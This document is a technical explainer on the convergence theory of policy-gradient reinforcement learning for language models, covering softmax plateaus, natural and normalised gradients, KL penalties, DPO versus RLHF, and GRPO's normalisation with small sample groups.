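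Slow unlearning helps explain how delays multiply. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that the best action now depends on what the policy will do later, so training may reinforce the wrong earlier decisions until the later ones are right. They prove that after n updates favouring one of two actions, policy gradient needs at least n updates in the other direction to return to its starting point. An update that instead maximises the likelihood of the action that currently looks best needs at most 2 + log(1 + 2ηn)/η. For 10,000 wrong updates and η = 0.1, that bound is about 78 updates. However, the faster update does not work when estimates of which action is best are noisy.

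Li and colleagues' bound applies to a decision process constructed to make convergence slow, and it doesn't show how common such processes are. It also doesn't apply to a policy that picks a whole response as one action. But a language model that generates token by token makes a chain of decisions, so the same mechanism could slow its training.

### Correcting the geometry

Plain gradient ascent measures the length of a step by the change in the parameters. This is a poor measure near a corner, where a rare response's logit can change a great deal while the policy hardly changes at all. *Natural policy gradient* measures the change in the policy's distribution instead. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F:

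θ ← θ + η · F⁻¹ ∇V.

For a tabular policy, this cancels the factor π(y) in the gradient. Each logit then changes by η · (r(y) − V), however rare the response is, and the new policy is proportional to π(y) · e^(η·r(y)). In the two-response example, the difference between the logits grows at a constant rate of 1. Raising the success probability from 0.0001 to one half takes 9.2 units of time instead of 5,009. Agarwal and colleagues also proved a convergence guarantee for natural policy gradient that does not depend on the number of states and actions, unlike the bound from Li and colleagues.

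*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary and natural policy gradient on a softmax linear policy. Four responses have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and two features each. The initial parameters give the worst response a probability of 98% and the best one about 7 × 10⁻¹³. At a learning rate of 0.2, ordinary policy gradient plateaus at rewards of 7 and 8 before reaching 9, in a run of 8.5 million steps. The paper shows 85 steps for natural policy gradient. The version it uses fits the rewards by least squares as a linear function of the features, then adds the fitted values, multiplied by the learning rate η, to the logits. The best response's logit starts 28 below the worst one's and gains 0.56 on it at every step, so it catches up in 50 steps.

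The matrix F has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it has about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries, which would take 16 exabytes just to store at two bytes each. Approximations avoid storing the full matrix but lose some of the correction. Li and colleagues describe PPO as based on natural policy gradient, but PPO doesn't invert a matrix and starts each iteration with the ordinary gradient, so it should still have much of the trouble with corners. Even an exact inverse wouldn't reveal the reward of a response that never appears in a sample.

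Rescaling the gradient is a correction that takes less computation. Mei, Gao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization* that, for a tabular policy, the curvature of the expected reward is at most three times the length of the gradient. Curvature is therefore small wherever the slope is small, so larger steps are safe on a plateau. Dividing the gradient by its length, with a learning rate of 1/6, shrinks the gap at least as fast as e^(−ct/12). If c is 0.0001, reducing a gap of 1 to 0.05 takes at most about 360,000 steps, whereas the 1/t bound allows up to ten billion. The result requires exact gradients. The gravity-well paper had reported that normalising the gradient did not work well even on simple problems, so the gain may depend on the details.

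### Gating out bad responses

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, act directly on the responses that hold the policy in a corner. They multiply each response's term in the policy gradient by a gate,

w(y) = σ( (r(y) − V) · (−log π(y)) / τ ),

where τ is a temperature. The product inside the brackets, which they call *delight*, is large when a response is both better than average and surprising. Take τ = 1 and a response with a probability of 0.001. Its gate is 0.97 if its reward is 0.5 above average and 0.03 if it is 0.5 below. A very common response has a gate near one half either way. Surprise is essential here. A gate based only on the advantage, r(y) − V, would give rare bad responses a fixed weight, and they could still hold the policy in the corner.

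As τ goes to zero, the gate keeps only the responses that are better than average. For this limit, Mei and Osband prove an escape bound. Suppose response j has nearly all the probability, and ε is what remains for the other K − 1 responses. If the best response has a probability of at least ε/K and ε is small enough, then within time

(4K / (Δ · ε)) · log( π(j)/π(y*) )

the best response either becomes as common as j or the policy leaves the region where the argument applies. All quantities are initial values, and Δ is the reward gap between the two responses.

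The bound is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities, but it also contains 1/ε, which grows as the policy gets closer to the corner. With only two responses, gating brings no gain, because there is no third, worse response to remove. If the good response starts with a probability of 0.0001, the zero-temperature rule takes about 5,015 units of time to reach one half, against 5,009 for ordinary policy gradient. Gating prevents a corner from attracting the policy, but the objective is still flat where the good response is rare.

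Gating can shorten the escape time considerably when some response is worse than the one the policy currently favours. Mei and Osband simulated three responses with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, starting with more than 90% of the probability on the middle one. As Δ fell from 0.5 to 0.01, the escape time grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ with gating, and considerably faster than that without it. They also prove that the gated method converges to the best policy at the 1/t rate for tabular policies.

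Shared parameters can break that guarantee. In their counterexample, two prompts are equally common and one parameter sets the probability p of an action on both. The action earns 10 on one prompt and −100 on the other, and the alternative earns 0. The expected reward is −45p, so the best p is zero, which ordinary policy gradient reaches. The zero-temperature gate discards the update whenever the action earns −100, and p settles at 1/11, for an expected reward of about −4.1. At τ = 1 it settles near 0.116, which is slightly worse. A language model shares nearly all its parameters between prompts, so a rule that gives less weight to bad outcomes could preserve rare but very harmful responses.

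Sharing didn't cause this failure in their test on a small neural network. They trained the network to give every handwritten digit the same wrong label for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then gave it 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The final error rose steadily with the length of the bad training under ordinary policy gradient, but hardly changed with gating. The task had ten possible answers, far fewer than the number of responses a language model can give.

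### Local maxima from shared features

The objective has no local maxima below the best value for a tabular policy, but it can have them for a policy with shared parameters, even one with only two features. In the four-response example, Mei, Dai and colleagues moved the feature vectors between responses while keeping the rewards, initial parameters and learning rate the same.

| Features of the responses with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6 | Can a linear score rank them correctly? | Policy gradient ends at | Natural policy gradient ends at |
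|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | No | 8 | 9 |
| (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | Yes | 9 | 8 |

In the middle row, the two best responses depend on the second parameter in opposite directions. To move from the response worth 8 to the one worth 9, that parameter must pass through zero, where the expected reward is below 7.7 whatever the value of the first parameter. Every path between them therefore lowers the expected reward before raising it, so training with small steps will not find the better response, however long it runs.

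Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient reaches the best response from any starting point under two conditions. Some linear score must rank all the responses in the order of their rewards, and each response's feature vector must have a larger dot product with itself than with any other response's. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since policy gradient reached the best response in another example that violates the ordering condition. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also makes keeping the reward order a key requirement. Natural policy gradient reaches the best response exactly when the least-squares fit to the rewards puts that response first. It fails in the last row because the fit gives the highest value to the response worth 8.

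How closely the features can reproduce the rewards matters much less. All three arrangements fit the rewards about equally badly. An exact fit also does not guarantee success if the condition on dot products fails. Checking the ordering for a finetuned language model would involve an astronomical number of responses and features that change during training.

### Tasks without traps

Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, look for local maxima in a small model of step-by-step reasoning. The policy reads T symbols, emits one token for each, and earns a reward of 1 only if the last token is the product of all the symbols under a given multiplication table. Each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column of the table. With only two distinct symbols, the task can be to compute the parity of a bit string.

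Their policies use a different kind of table from the earlier ones, in which each cell holds a distribution over next tokens for a given position, nearby input symbols and previous token. An *untied* policy has separate cells for each position, while a *tied* policy uses the same cells at every position.

To analyse the landscape, they borrow a model from the physics of magnets. Each cell becomes a spin that can point in as many directions as there are tokens, so a deterministic policy is one configuration of all the spins. The energy of a configuration is minus its expected reward. Training with an entropy bonus minimises

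−J(π) − τ · (sum of the cells' entropies),

where J is the expected reward and τ acts as the temperature. For untied policies, this loss can never fall below the free energy of the spin model, −τ log Z, where Z is the sum of e^(J/τ) over all deterministic policies. The spin model therefore limits what training can achieve.

For untied policies, the expected reward is linear in each cell's distribution when the other cells are fixed. So if a policy at a local maximum mixes two tokens in a cell, both must lead to the same expected reward, and the policy can shift probability to either one without lowering it. Every local maximum is therefore connected to a deterministic policy by a path of constant expected reward, and it is enough to search among deterministic policies.

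Rubin and Ringel prove that untied policies which see the current symbol and the previous token have no traps when the inputs are uniformly random. From any deterministic policy, a finite series of single-cell changes leads to perfect reward, and no change lowers the reward. The proof starts with positions where the policy emits the same token for two different partial products, which loses information that later steps need. There are as many tokens as possible products, so if two products share a token, another token is unused. The policy can start using that token without losing reward. Once no products share a token, the remaining cells can be corrected in the same way.

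Expected reward never falls along the path to the best policy, but it may stay level for a long time. For the parity of five bits, their formula implies 262,144 deterministic policies, of which only 16 always give the right answer. In 242,144 of them, or 92%, some step destroys the information needed, so the expected reward is exactly one half and changing the other steps does not improve it.

A random search that changes one cell at a time and accepts changes that leave the reward the same solved all the untied tasks tested. Policy updates using exact expected rewards often failed because they do not drift across regions of equal reward. Redrawing 2% of the cells at random every ten iterations helped considerably, and a strong entropy bonus helped in about half the cases. In these tasks, the runs stalled on plateaus rather than at the local optima that researchers often blame for stalled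 runs.

Two changes to the set-up create real traps. When the policies were tied, most runs were trapped, but the trapped policies failed on only a few particular inputs. When each input symbol tended to repeat the previous one, only about 12% of runs were trapped, but their policies failed on a sizeable share of inputs.

### From tables to transformers

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, as in the tied case, but it also receives information about position. Rubin and Ringel found that a transformer with 791,000 parameters could reproduce untied tables. They trained it on successive policies along an escape path, then moved in a straight line between the resulting weights. The reward never dropped on 159 of 180 such moves, and it dropped by at most 0.002 on the others. This shows that the sampled policies are connected by paths with little or no loss of reward, but not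 that policy gradient would find those paths.

They then trained transformers from scratch with REINFORCE, rewarding only the last token and gradually lengthening the inputs. With an entropy coefficient of up to 0.1, every run performed at chance on inputs of length eight. At 0.3, five of eight runs on one five-symbol task and three of eight on another passed 95% accuracy at that length, and some went on to reach lengths of 18 and 20. A coefficient of 0.3 is ten to a hundred times larger than usual, and Rubin and Ringel expect it to damage a pretrained model's useful behaviour.

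The mechanism behind corners should also apply to language models, because they too use a softmax. The digit experiment supports this for a small network. The guarantee of eventually reaching the best policy doesn't apply, since shared parameters can create local maxima. Shared parameters can also shorten a plateau, so the time a tabular policy takes to escape one is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the time a neural network takes. It is unknown whether stalled runs of large pretrained models are mostly at local maxima or on plateaus.

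## What the KL penalty does to the objective and to convergence rates

The 1/t rate and the plateaus of plain policy gradient are results about expected reward alone, while RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty. The penalty changes which policy is best and can make convergence exponentially fast in the long run, but it leaves the flat regions in place.

### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

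J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

To find its maximum, define a new policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this into J(π) cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. The table applies the formula to the earlier policy with a poor, a fair and an excellent response.

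| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at λ = 0.5 | Optimum at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.60 | 0.346 | 0.002 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.611 | 0.208 |
| Excellent | 1 | 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.790 |
| *Expected reward* | | 0.205 | 0.348 | 0.894 |

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by e^(reward difference/λ). The excellent response is 39 times less likely than the fair one under the reference policy, and its reward is 0.5 higher, so it becomes the more likely of the two only if e^(0.5/λ) exceeds 39, or λ is below about 0.14. Its probability is only 4% at λ = 0.5, even after unlimited training, but the optimum gives it 99.8% at λ = 0.05, the value in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

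### Concave in the probabilities but not in the logits

J is strictly concave in the response probabilities, because the expected reward is linear in them and the penalty contributes a second derivative of −λ/π(y) for each response. An algorithm that could change the probabilities directly would therefore have only one maximum to find.

Policy gradient updates the logits instead, and J is not concave in the logits. If a concave function slopes down in some direction, it keeps falling at least that steeply, so a concave function of unrestricted parameters has no lower bound unless it is constant. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log(1/p), where p is the smallest reference probability, so J stays within a fixed range however extreme the logits become. Since J is bounded and not constant, it cannot be concave.

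With two responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and d again the good response's logit minus the bad one's, the slope is

dJ/dd = p(1 − p) · (1 − λ(d − d_ref)),

where p is now the good response's probability and d_ref is the value of d under the reference policy. The penalty adds the second factor and so puts the peak at d = d_ref + 1/λ instead of at infinity. The first factor, which made the S-curve flat at its ends, is still there.

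### No help at the starting point

When training begins, d equals d_ref and the slope is the same as it would be without a penalty. This also holds for a transformer or any other differentiable policy, because the KL divergence is never negative and is zero at the reference policy, so the penalty is minimised there and its gradient is zero. After a small parameter change Δ, the penalty is approximately (λ/2) · ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. It therefore grows in every direction that changes the policy's distribution, and can only pull the policy back toward the reference policy.

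In the two-response example with an initial success probability of 0.0001, a KL penalty with λ = 0.05 increases the time for that probability to reach one half from 5,009 units to about 5,290.

An entropy bonus, which adds λ times the policy's entropy to the objective, is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant. Its gradient is not zero at the start of training unless the policy is already uniform. The bonus raises the probability of rare responses, whether they are good or bad.

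### Exponential convergence and its constant

In their paper on convergence rates, Mei and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus makes the gap to the regularised optimum shrink by at least a constant factor per step. Optimisation researchers call this *linear convergence*, because the logarithm of the gap falls along a straight line. The theorem assumes a tabular policy, exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a learning rate η of at most 1/λ. It extends to the KL penalty, since

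r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = [r(y) + λ log π_ref(y)] − λ log π(y),

which is an entropy bonus with a shifted reward. The shift changes the constants but not the argument.

The reason for the faster rate is easiest to see under gradient flow. Write θ\* for the logits of the optimum. The penalised reward of a response equals λ(θ\*(y) − θ(y)) plus a constant, so the policy gradient formula becomes

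dθ/dt = λ · H(π) · (θ\* − θ), where H(π) = diag(π) − ππᵀ.

Leaving aside a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the policy, the distance to θ\* shrinks at a rate of at least λ times the smallest response probability. For discrete steps, the gap in the penalised objective after t steps is at most a constant times

e^(−2λη · c · t),

where c is the lowest probability that any response has at any point in training. Mei and colleagues prove that c is positive when λ is. Without regularisation it would be zero, because training drives the probability of every inferior response towards zero.

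They also express the change as a Łojasiewicz inequality:

‖∇J‖ ≥ √(2λ) · min π(y) · √(J\* − J).

With the KL penalty, the lower bound on the gradient contains the square root of the gap to the optimum instead of the gap itself. When the gap is 0.0001, its square root is a hundred times larger, so the gradient stays useful much closer to the optimum. However, the bound then depends on the probability of the rarest response, good or bad, instead of the probability of the best response.

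That constant, c, can be tiny. In the three-response example, it is at most the smallest probability of any response at the start or at the optimum. With a learning rate of 1, the theorem's exponential factor takes at least 100 steps to fall by a factor of e when λ is 0.5, at least 2,300 when λ is 0.1, and at least 81 million when λ is 0.05, because the optimum's smallest probability shrinks exponentially in 1/λ. At λ = 0.05, the slowest part of training is the poor response settling at a probability of about one in ten million, which hardly affects the reward. But the bound doesn't rule out a long plateau before that. For a language model with 16 billion possible two-token responses, the starting probabilities alone put c below 10⁻¹⁰.

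To reach the best policy rather than the regularised optimum, Mei and colleagues suggest training with the entropy bonus first and then switching it off. The entropy-regularised optimum gives higher-reward responses higher probability, so the best response is the most likely one when the second stage starts, and its probability never falls below one over the number of responses. The first stage takes on the order of e^(1/λ) steps, multiplied by a factor that grows logarithmically as the gap between the two best rewards shrinks. With a KL penalty and an uneven reference policy, the best response is no longer guaranteed to start as the most likely. At λ = 0.5 in the table, switching off the penalty at the optimum would start plain policy gradient from a policy that gives the fair response a probability of 61% and the excellent response 4%.

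### Softmax linear policies and continuous actions

The argument extends to softmax linear policies if each response counts as a single action and the reward is linear in the policy's features, up to a constant for each prompt. Let w be the reward's weights and θ_ref the parameters of the reference policy. Then

∇J = λ · F(θ) · (θ\* − θ), where θ\* = θ_ref + w/λ.

F has no negative eigenvalues, so under gradient flow the parameters never move further from θ\*. If the features distinguish the responses in every direction, F's smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number everywhere within the starting distance of θ\*, and convergence is exponential. An exact linear fit to the rewards therefore guarantees that training reaches the penalised optimum, whereas without a penalty it did not guarantee success. But the distance from θ_ref to θ\* grows as 1/λ, and F's smallest eigenvalue can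 shrink exponentially with that distance.

A policy that makes several decisions in a row is harder to analyse, because θ\* then moves as the policy's later decisions change. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, prove exponential convergence for this case with continuous actions. Their policies have log-linear densities, the continuous counterpart of the softmax linear policy. The main theorem assumes

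- gradient flow with exact gradients, bounded costs and a compact set of actions;
- regularised action values that are linear in the features for every policy, up to a constant for each state;
- features that vary continuously with the action, such that for any weighting of the features, the actions with the highest weighted sum have probability zero under the reference distribution.

The last assumption makes the KL divergence grow without limit as the parameters do. Since the objective never gets worse under gradient flow and the costs are bounded, the parameters cannot grow without limit, and the Fisher matrix stays bounded away from zero.

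Trigonometric features satisfy the assumption, but some ordinary choices do not. With four piecewise-linear "hat" functions on the interval from 0 to 1, one weighted sum reaches its maximum across the whole middle third. As the parameters grow in the direction of those weights, the KL divergence levels off at log 3, or about 1.1, so the penalty cannot stop them from growing.

The assumption never holds for text, because when there are finitely many responses and the reference policy can produce all of them, the top-scoring response has positive probability. Chen and colleagues therefore present their theorem as a complement to the tabular one. It extends the theory to problems such as robot control, but not to language models.

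### Replacing the softmax

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tabular setting but changes how logits become probabilities. A softmax policy with logits θ, measured relative to a reference policy π_ref, is the distribution ν that maximises Σ ν(y)θ(y) − KL(ν ‖ π_ref). The paper's *f-softargmax* replaces KL with another f-divergence, a member of the same family of measures of how two distributions differ. The training objective uses the same divergence as its penalty.

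One option is the Tsallis divergence with a parameter α between 0 and 1, which makes a response's probability fall as a power of its logit instead of exponentially. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and training has moved their logits 20 apart. The softmax gives the response with the lower logit a probability of about two in a billion, while the Tsallis version with α = 0.5 gives it 0.4%. A policy that strongly favours the wrong response can therefore recover much sooner.

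Labbi and colleagues prove a Łojasiewicz inequality for any divergence that meets certain smoothness conditions, provided every response has positive reference probability and training starts from every state with positive probability. The inequality's constant is proportional to λ and to the square of the smallest weight in the gradient formula. For the softmax with a KL penalty, the best constant they guarantee throughout training is exponentially small in the problem's parameters, so the landscape stays flat despite the penalty. For the Tsallis version, the guaranteed constant shrinks only polynomially. Their guarantees also cover gradients estimated from samples.

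The Tsallis version does not help at the beginning of training. At the reference policy, it has the same gradient as the softmax, π_ref(y) · (r(y) − V), and its smallest weight is the smallest reference probability. If the reference policy almost never produces a good response, the objective is equally flat at the start under both.

### Direct preference optimisation

The closed-form optimum also makes it possible to skip policy gradient altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, inserts r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z into the Bradley–Terry formula. Because Z is the same for both responses, it cancels, and training minimises the average over recorded comparisons of

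−log σ( λ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − λ log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. There is no separate reward model, and the algorithm does not need to sample from the policy.

For a softmax linear policy with features ψ, the difference log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) equals θ · z, where z = ψ(y_w) − ψ(y_l), because the softmax's denominator cancels as well. Each term of the loss becomes

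−log σ( λ θ · z − b ), where b = λ log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)).

The function −log σ is convex and its argument is linear in θ, so the loss is convex. It is a logistic regression with a fixed offset. For a neural network, the log-probabilities are not linear in the parameters, so the loss is no longer convex.

At the start of DPO training, each comparison contributes a gradient of length (λ/2)‖z‖, however unlikely the two responses are under the policy. In the two-response example, suppose the initial success probability is 0.0001, λ = 0.05, and there are unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO and penalised policy gradient then have the same optimum, but under gradient flow DPO takes about 550 units of time to reach a success probability of one half, while penalised policy gradient takes 5,290.

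### The statistical price

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare how good a policy each method can learn from n comparisons. They assume finitely many prompts and responses, Bradley–Terry labels, a ground truth reward linear in d_R features and a softmax linear policy with d_P features. For DPO, the reference policy must also belong to the same class, the policy's features must be able to express the reward, and n must be large enough. If both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly, the shortfall in ground truth reward is of order

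- √(d_R/n) for RLHF, up to logarithmic factors;
- d_P/(λn) for DPO.

The penalty itself also adds to the shortfall of both RLHF and DPO, by at most λ times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. RLHF can reduce this term by lowering λ, but for DPO a lower λ makes the other term larger. The best compromise for DPO is λ of order √(d_P/n), which gives a shortfall of the same order. RLHF then has the advantage when the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

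Ignoring constants that the theorems leave open, the two bounds are equal at 40,000 comparisons when there are 100 features for each and λ is fixed at 0.05. RLHF has the smaller bound with fewer comparisons, and DPO has the smaller bound with more. Nika and colleagues remark that language models usually have more dimensions than comparisons, which would favour RLHF. But the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 1, and neither bound is informative when dimensions outnumber comparisons.

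DPO handles a reward that is not linear in the features better than RLHF does. If the best linear fit is off by up to ε, RLHF's bound rises by 2ε regardless of the amount of data. DPO's bound also has an extra term, but it shrinks with more data if λ falls as 1/√n and the optimal penalised policy is still close to a softmax linear policy.

Nika and colleagues also prove exponential convergence for both optimisation problems. For gradient descent on the DPO loss, the rate is (1 − λ/n)^t. With λ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, that factor halves about every 140,000 steps. Their faster rate for RLHF's policy stage, e^(−t)/λ, applies to an update that multiplies the gradient by a matrix, much as natural policy gradient does, and not to ordinary policy gradient. The proof also requires at least as many features as there are combinations of prompt and response in the data, which makes the policy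 as flexible as a tabular one.

### Difficulties that move into the data

Both statistical bounds also contain a factor that grows when the comparisons leave some direction in feature space untested. If no recorded pair shows whether a kind of response is good, the DPO loss is flat in that direction, so its convexity does not help. The quick success in the two-response example depended on someone having already found the good response and put it in the dataset.

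Suppose instead that developers sample both responses of every pair from the reference policy. A response with a probability of 0.0001 then appears in only one pair in 5,000. For small reward differences, the Bradley–Terry formula is nearly linear, and averaging over such pairs gives an initial DPO step direction of approximately

(λ/2) · ∇V,

where ∇V is the ordinary policy gradient. Low reward variance therefore makes DPO's gradient vanish too. DPO avoids the flat start only if the comparisons include good responses that the policy would rarely have produced itself.

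When labels are scarce, every recorded comparison of two responses may favour the same one. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between their logits grows, whatever the value of λ, so the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves.

### Collecting comparisons during training

Online methods gather new comparisons from the current policy, which fills some gaps in the data, but the objective is no longer convex. SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment) applies the DPO formula to pairs that the policy has just generated, so changing the parameters changes both the pairs and the loss on each pair. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this objective for log-linear policies with features of length at most 1. They restrict the parameters to a ball around the starting point and assume that the Fisher matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays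 above a positive constant throughout the ball.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the objective is strongly concave within a distance B of the start if λB is below about 0.174. Within that region, the policy's implied preference between any two responses stays between 41% and 59%, so the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that has learned any clear preference.

Wu and colleagues modify SAIL by subtracting a multiple of KL(π_ref ‖ π) from its objective. They call this a reverse KL penalty, although it runs in the opposite direction to the usual RLHF penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref). Up to an additive constant, it equals the supervised finetuning loss on responses sampled from the reference policy, which is convex for a softmax linear policy. Its second derivative is the Fisher matrix, so a large enough multiple makes the objective strongly concave on the parameter ball, and exact gradient ascent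 then converges exponentially. A larger multiple also pulls the policy more strongly towards the reference policy. Both penalties have zero gradient at the reference policy. In experiments on simulated robots and language models, the modified method outperformed the original SAIL.

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that a reward exists. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward can reproduce. The aim is instead to find a policy that no other policy beats on average, after a KL penalty for each. When a policy trains by playing against itself, every update also changes its opponent. With exact gradients, Tiapkin and colleagues prove exponential convergence if the objective is smooth, a Łojasiewicz inequality with constant m holds, and λm is at least G², where λ is the penalty weight and G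 limits how fast the policy changes with its parameters. A weaker penalty may leave the updates unstable. They remove the condition on λm by adding a second KL penalty towards a recent version of the policy, which is updated during training.

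## Sampled gradients, noise and step size

Most convergence theorems assume the exact policy gradient, but real training runs estimate it from only a few sampled responses per prompt. Those samples may carry no information about which responses are better. Even when they do, the update only approximates the true gradient direction, which limits the safe step size.

### The gradient gap

Let p be the success rate on a prompt whose reward is 0 or 1, and call ∇log π(y) the *score vector* of response y. Let g⁺ be the average score vector of the policy's correct responses and g⁻ that of its incorrect ones. Incorrect responses earn nothing, so the policy gradient formula reduces to

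∇p = p · g⁺.

Score vectors average to zero over all responses, which means that p · g⁺ + (1 − p) · g⁻ = 0. Solving for g⁻ gives g⁺ − g⁻ = g⁺/(1 − p), and therefore

∇p = p(1 − p) · (g⁺ − g⁻).

*On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) calls g⁺ − g⁻ the *gradient gap*. This gap is also the gradient of the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). The factor multiplying the gap is the reward variance.

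A large gradient needs a high reward variance, but high variance does not guarantee a large gradient. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and four possible responses. The two correct responses have logits θ and −θ, and the two incorrect ones have logits of 0. At θ = 0 every response has probability ¼, so the success rate p is ½ and the reward variance is at its maximum of 0.25. But the gradient is zero, because raising θ from this point increases the probability of one correct response at the same rate as it lowers the other's. Exact gradient ascent therefore never leaves θ = 0, even though the success rate would approach 1 if θ moved far enough in either direction. Sampling noise can move θ off this point. With a baseline of ½, a single correct sample moves θ by half the learning rate, and the exact gradient then moves it further in the same direction.

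A tabular policy's gap cannot be exactly zero, but it can be very small. With a million equally likely responses, half of them correct, the gap has length 0.002 and the gradient has length 0.0005, although the variance is again 0.25. A language model may have a larger gradient because its responses share parameters. If the correct responses have a feature in common, training can reinforce that feature in all of them at once.

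### What GRPO's normalisation can and cannot do

In the limit of very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces the factor p(1 − p) with its square root, which is ten times larger at p = 0.01. In the two-response example with an initial success probability of 0.0001, exact policy gradient took 5,009 units of time to reach a success probability of one half. With the division, the difference between the logits grows at the rate 2√(p(1 − p)), and the time falls to 100 units.

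Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also changes what GRPO maximises. Ignoring clipping and the division by response length, the update for a prompt with success rate p becomes ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p). Over many prompts, GRPO therefore maximises the average of this function instead of the average success rate. A small gain in p counts about five times as much when p is 1% or 99% as when it is 50%.

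Actual groups are small, though. With eight responses and p = 0.01, the chance that none is correct is 0.99⁸, or 92%. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no reward signal. At p = 0.0001, this happens in 99.9% of groups. A 95% chance of at least one correct response requires 299 samples at p = 0.01 and about 30,000 at p = 0.0001. Developers can filter out these prompts, but filtering doesn't produce the missing correct responses.

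Small groups also weaken the normalisation when a correct response does turn up. GRPO uses the group's own standard deviation, which is 0.33 for one correct response out of eight, and not the policy's, which is 0.0995 at p = 0.01. If k of N responses are correct, the average update is

(√(k(N − k))/N) · (g⁺ − g⁻).

Averaging this over groups of eight at p = 0.01 gives a factor of 0.026, only 2.6 times the factor without the division. For groups of size N, when p is far below 1/N, the factor is approximately p · √(N − 1), so it shrinks in proportion to p, as with the plain gradient. In the two-response example, following the average update for groups of eight takes about 1,900 units of time rather than 100.

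### How large a step can be

Suk and Duan's theorems treat an update as a step of size η in a direction w, a vector of length at most 1. The update's *alignment* a is the dot product of w and the gradient gap. The theorems assume that score vectors have length at most G and change by at most S times the distance the parameters move. For η up to 1/(2√S), a step changes the log-odds of success by η · a, with an error of at most (S + 8G²) · η².

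The gain is proportional to the step size and the possible error to its square, so small steps are safe and large ones may not be. If every step satisfies

η ≤ a / (2(S + 8G²)),

the error can cancel at most half of the gain. (When the alignment is negative, η must be zero.) Let M be the sum of η · a over all steps so far, and p₀ the initial success rate. Then

p ≥ p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) · e^(−M/2)).

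The success rate therefore tends to 1 if M grows without limit. If the alignment also stays above some positive number, a constant step size makes the failure rate fall exponentially.

Training stagnates if M stays below some constant C and the accumulated error bound stays below another constant, C′. The log-odds then never rise by more than C + C′. For example, if p₀ is 0.01 and C + C′ is 3, the success rate never exceeds 17%. (The theorem as printed has the wrong sign in an exponent, but its proof gives this bound.)

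The exponential rate is consistent with the 1/t limit on plain policy gradient because η measures the length of the step itself. Plain policy gradient with learning rate α takes steps of length α · p(1 − p) · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖, which are tiny wherever the objective is flat. In the two-response example, the largest step that satisfies the condition corresponds to a learning rate of about 300 at p = 0.0001 and 0.12 at p = ½. A run that adjusted its learning rate to take the largest such step each time would get from p = 0.0001 to p = ½ in about 152 steps. It would need the exact gradient, however, and a few samples at p = 0.0001 give almost no information about it.

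A second theorem shows that steps can be too large even when every update has positive alignment. Suk and Duan construct a problem with one correct response and two incorrect ones. Each update moves probability away from the more likely incorrect response, which would help if the step were short. But the step is so long that the two incorrect responses merely swap places. Each update also slightly lowers the correct response's logit, and these losses accumulate until the success rate reaches zero. If a is a lower limit on the alignment, this happens for any constant step size between

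60a/(S + G²) and 1/(2√(S + G²)).

Suk and Duan overstate the result when they describe it as collapse despite "perfect" update directions. The updates in their construction are at least 86 degrees from the gradient gap, almost perpendicular to it. Exact gradient steps of the same length would raise the correct response's logit. The theorem is better evidence about badly misdirected updates, such as those from very noisy samples, than about exact gradients.

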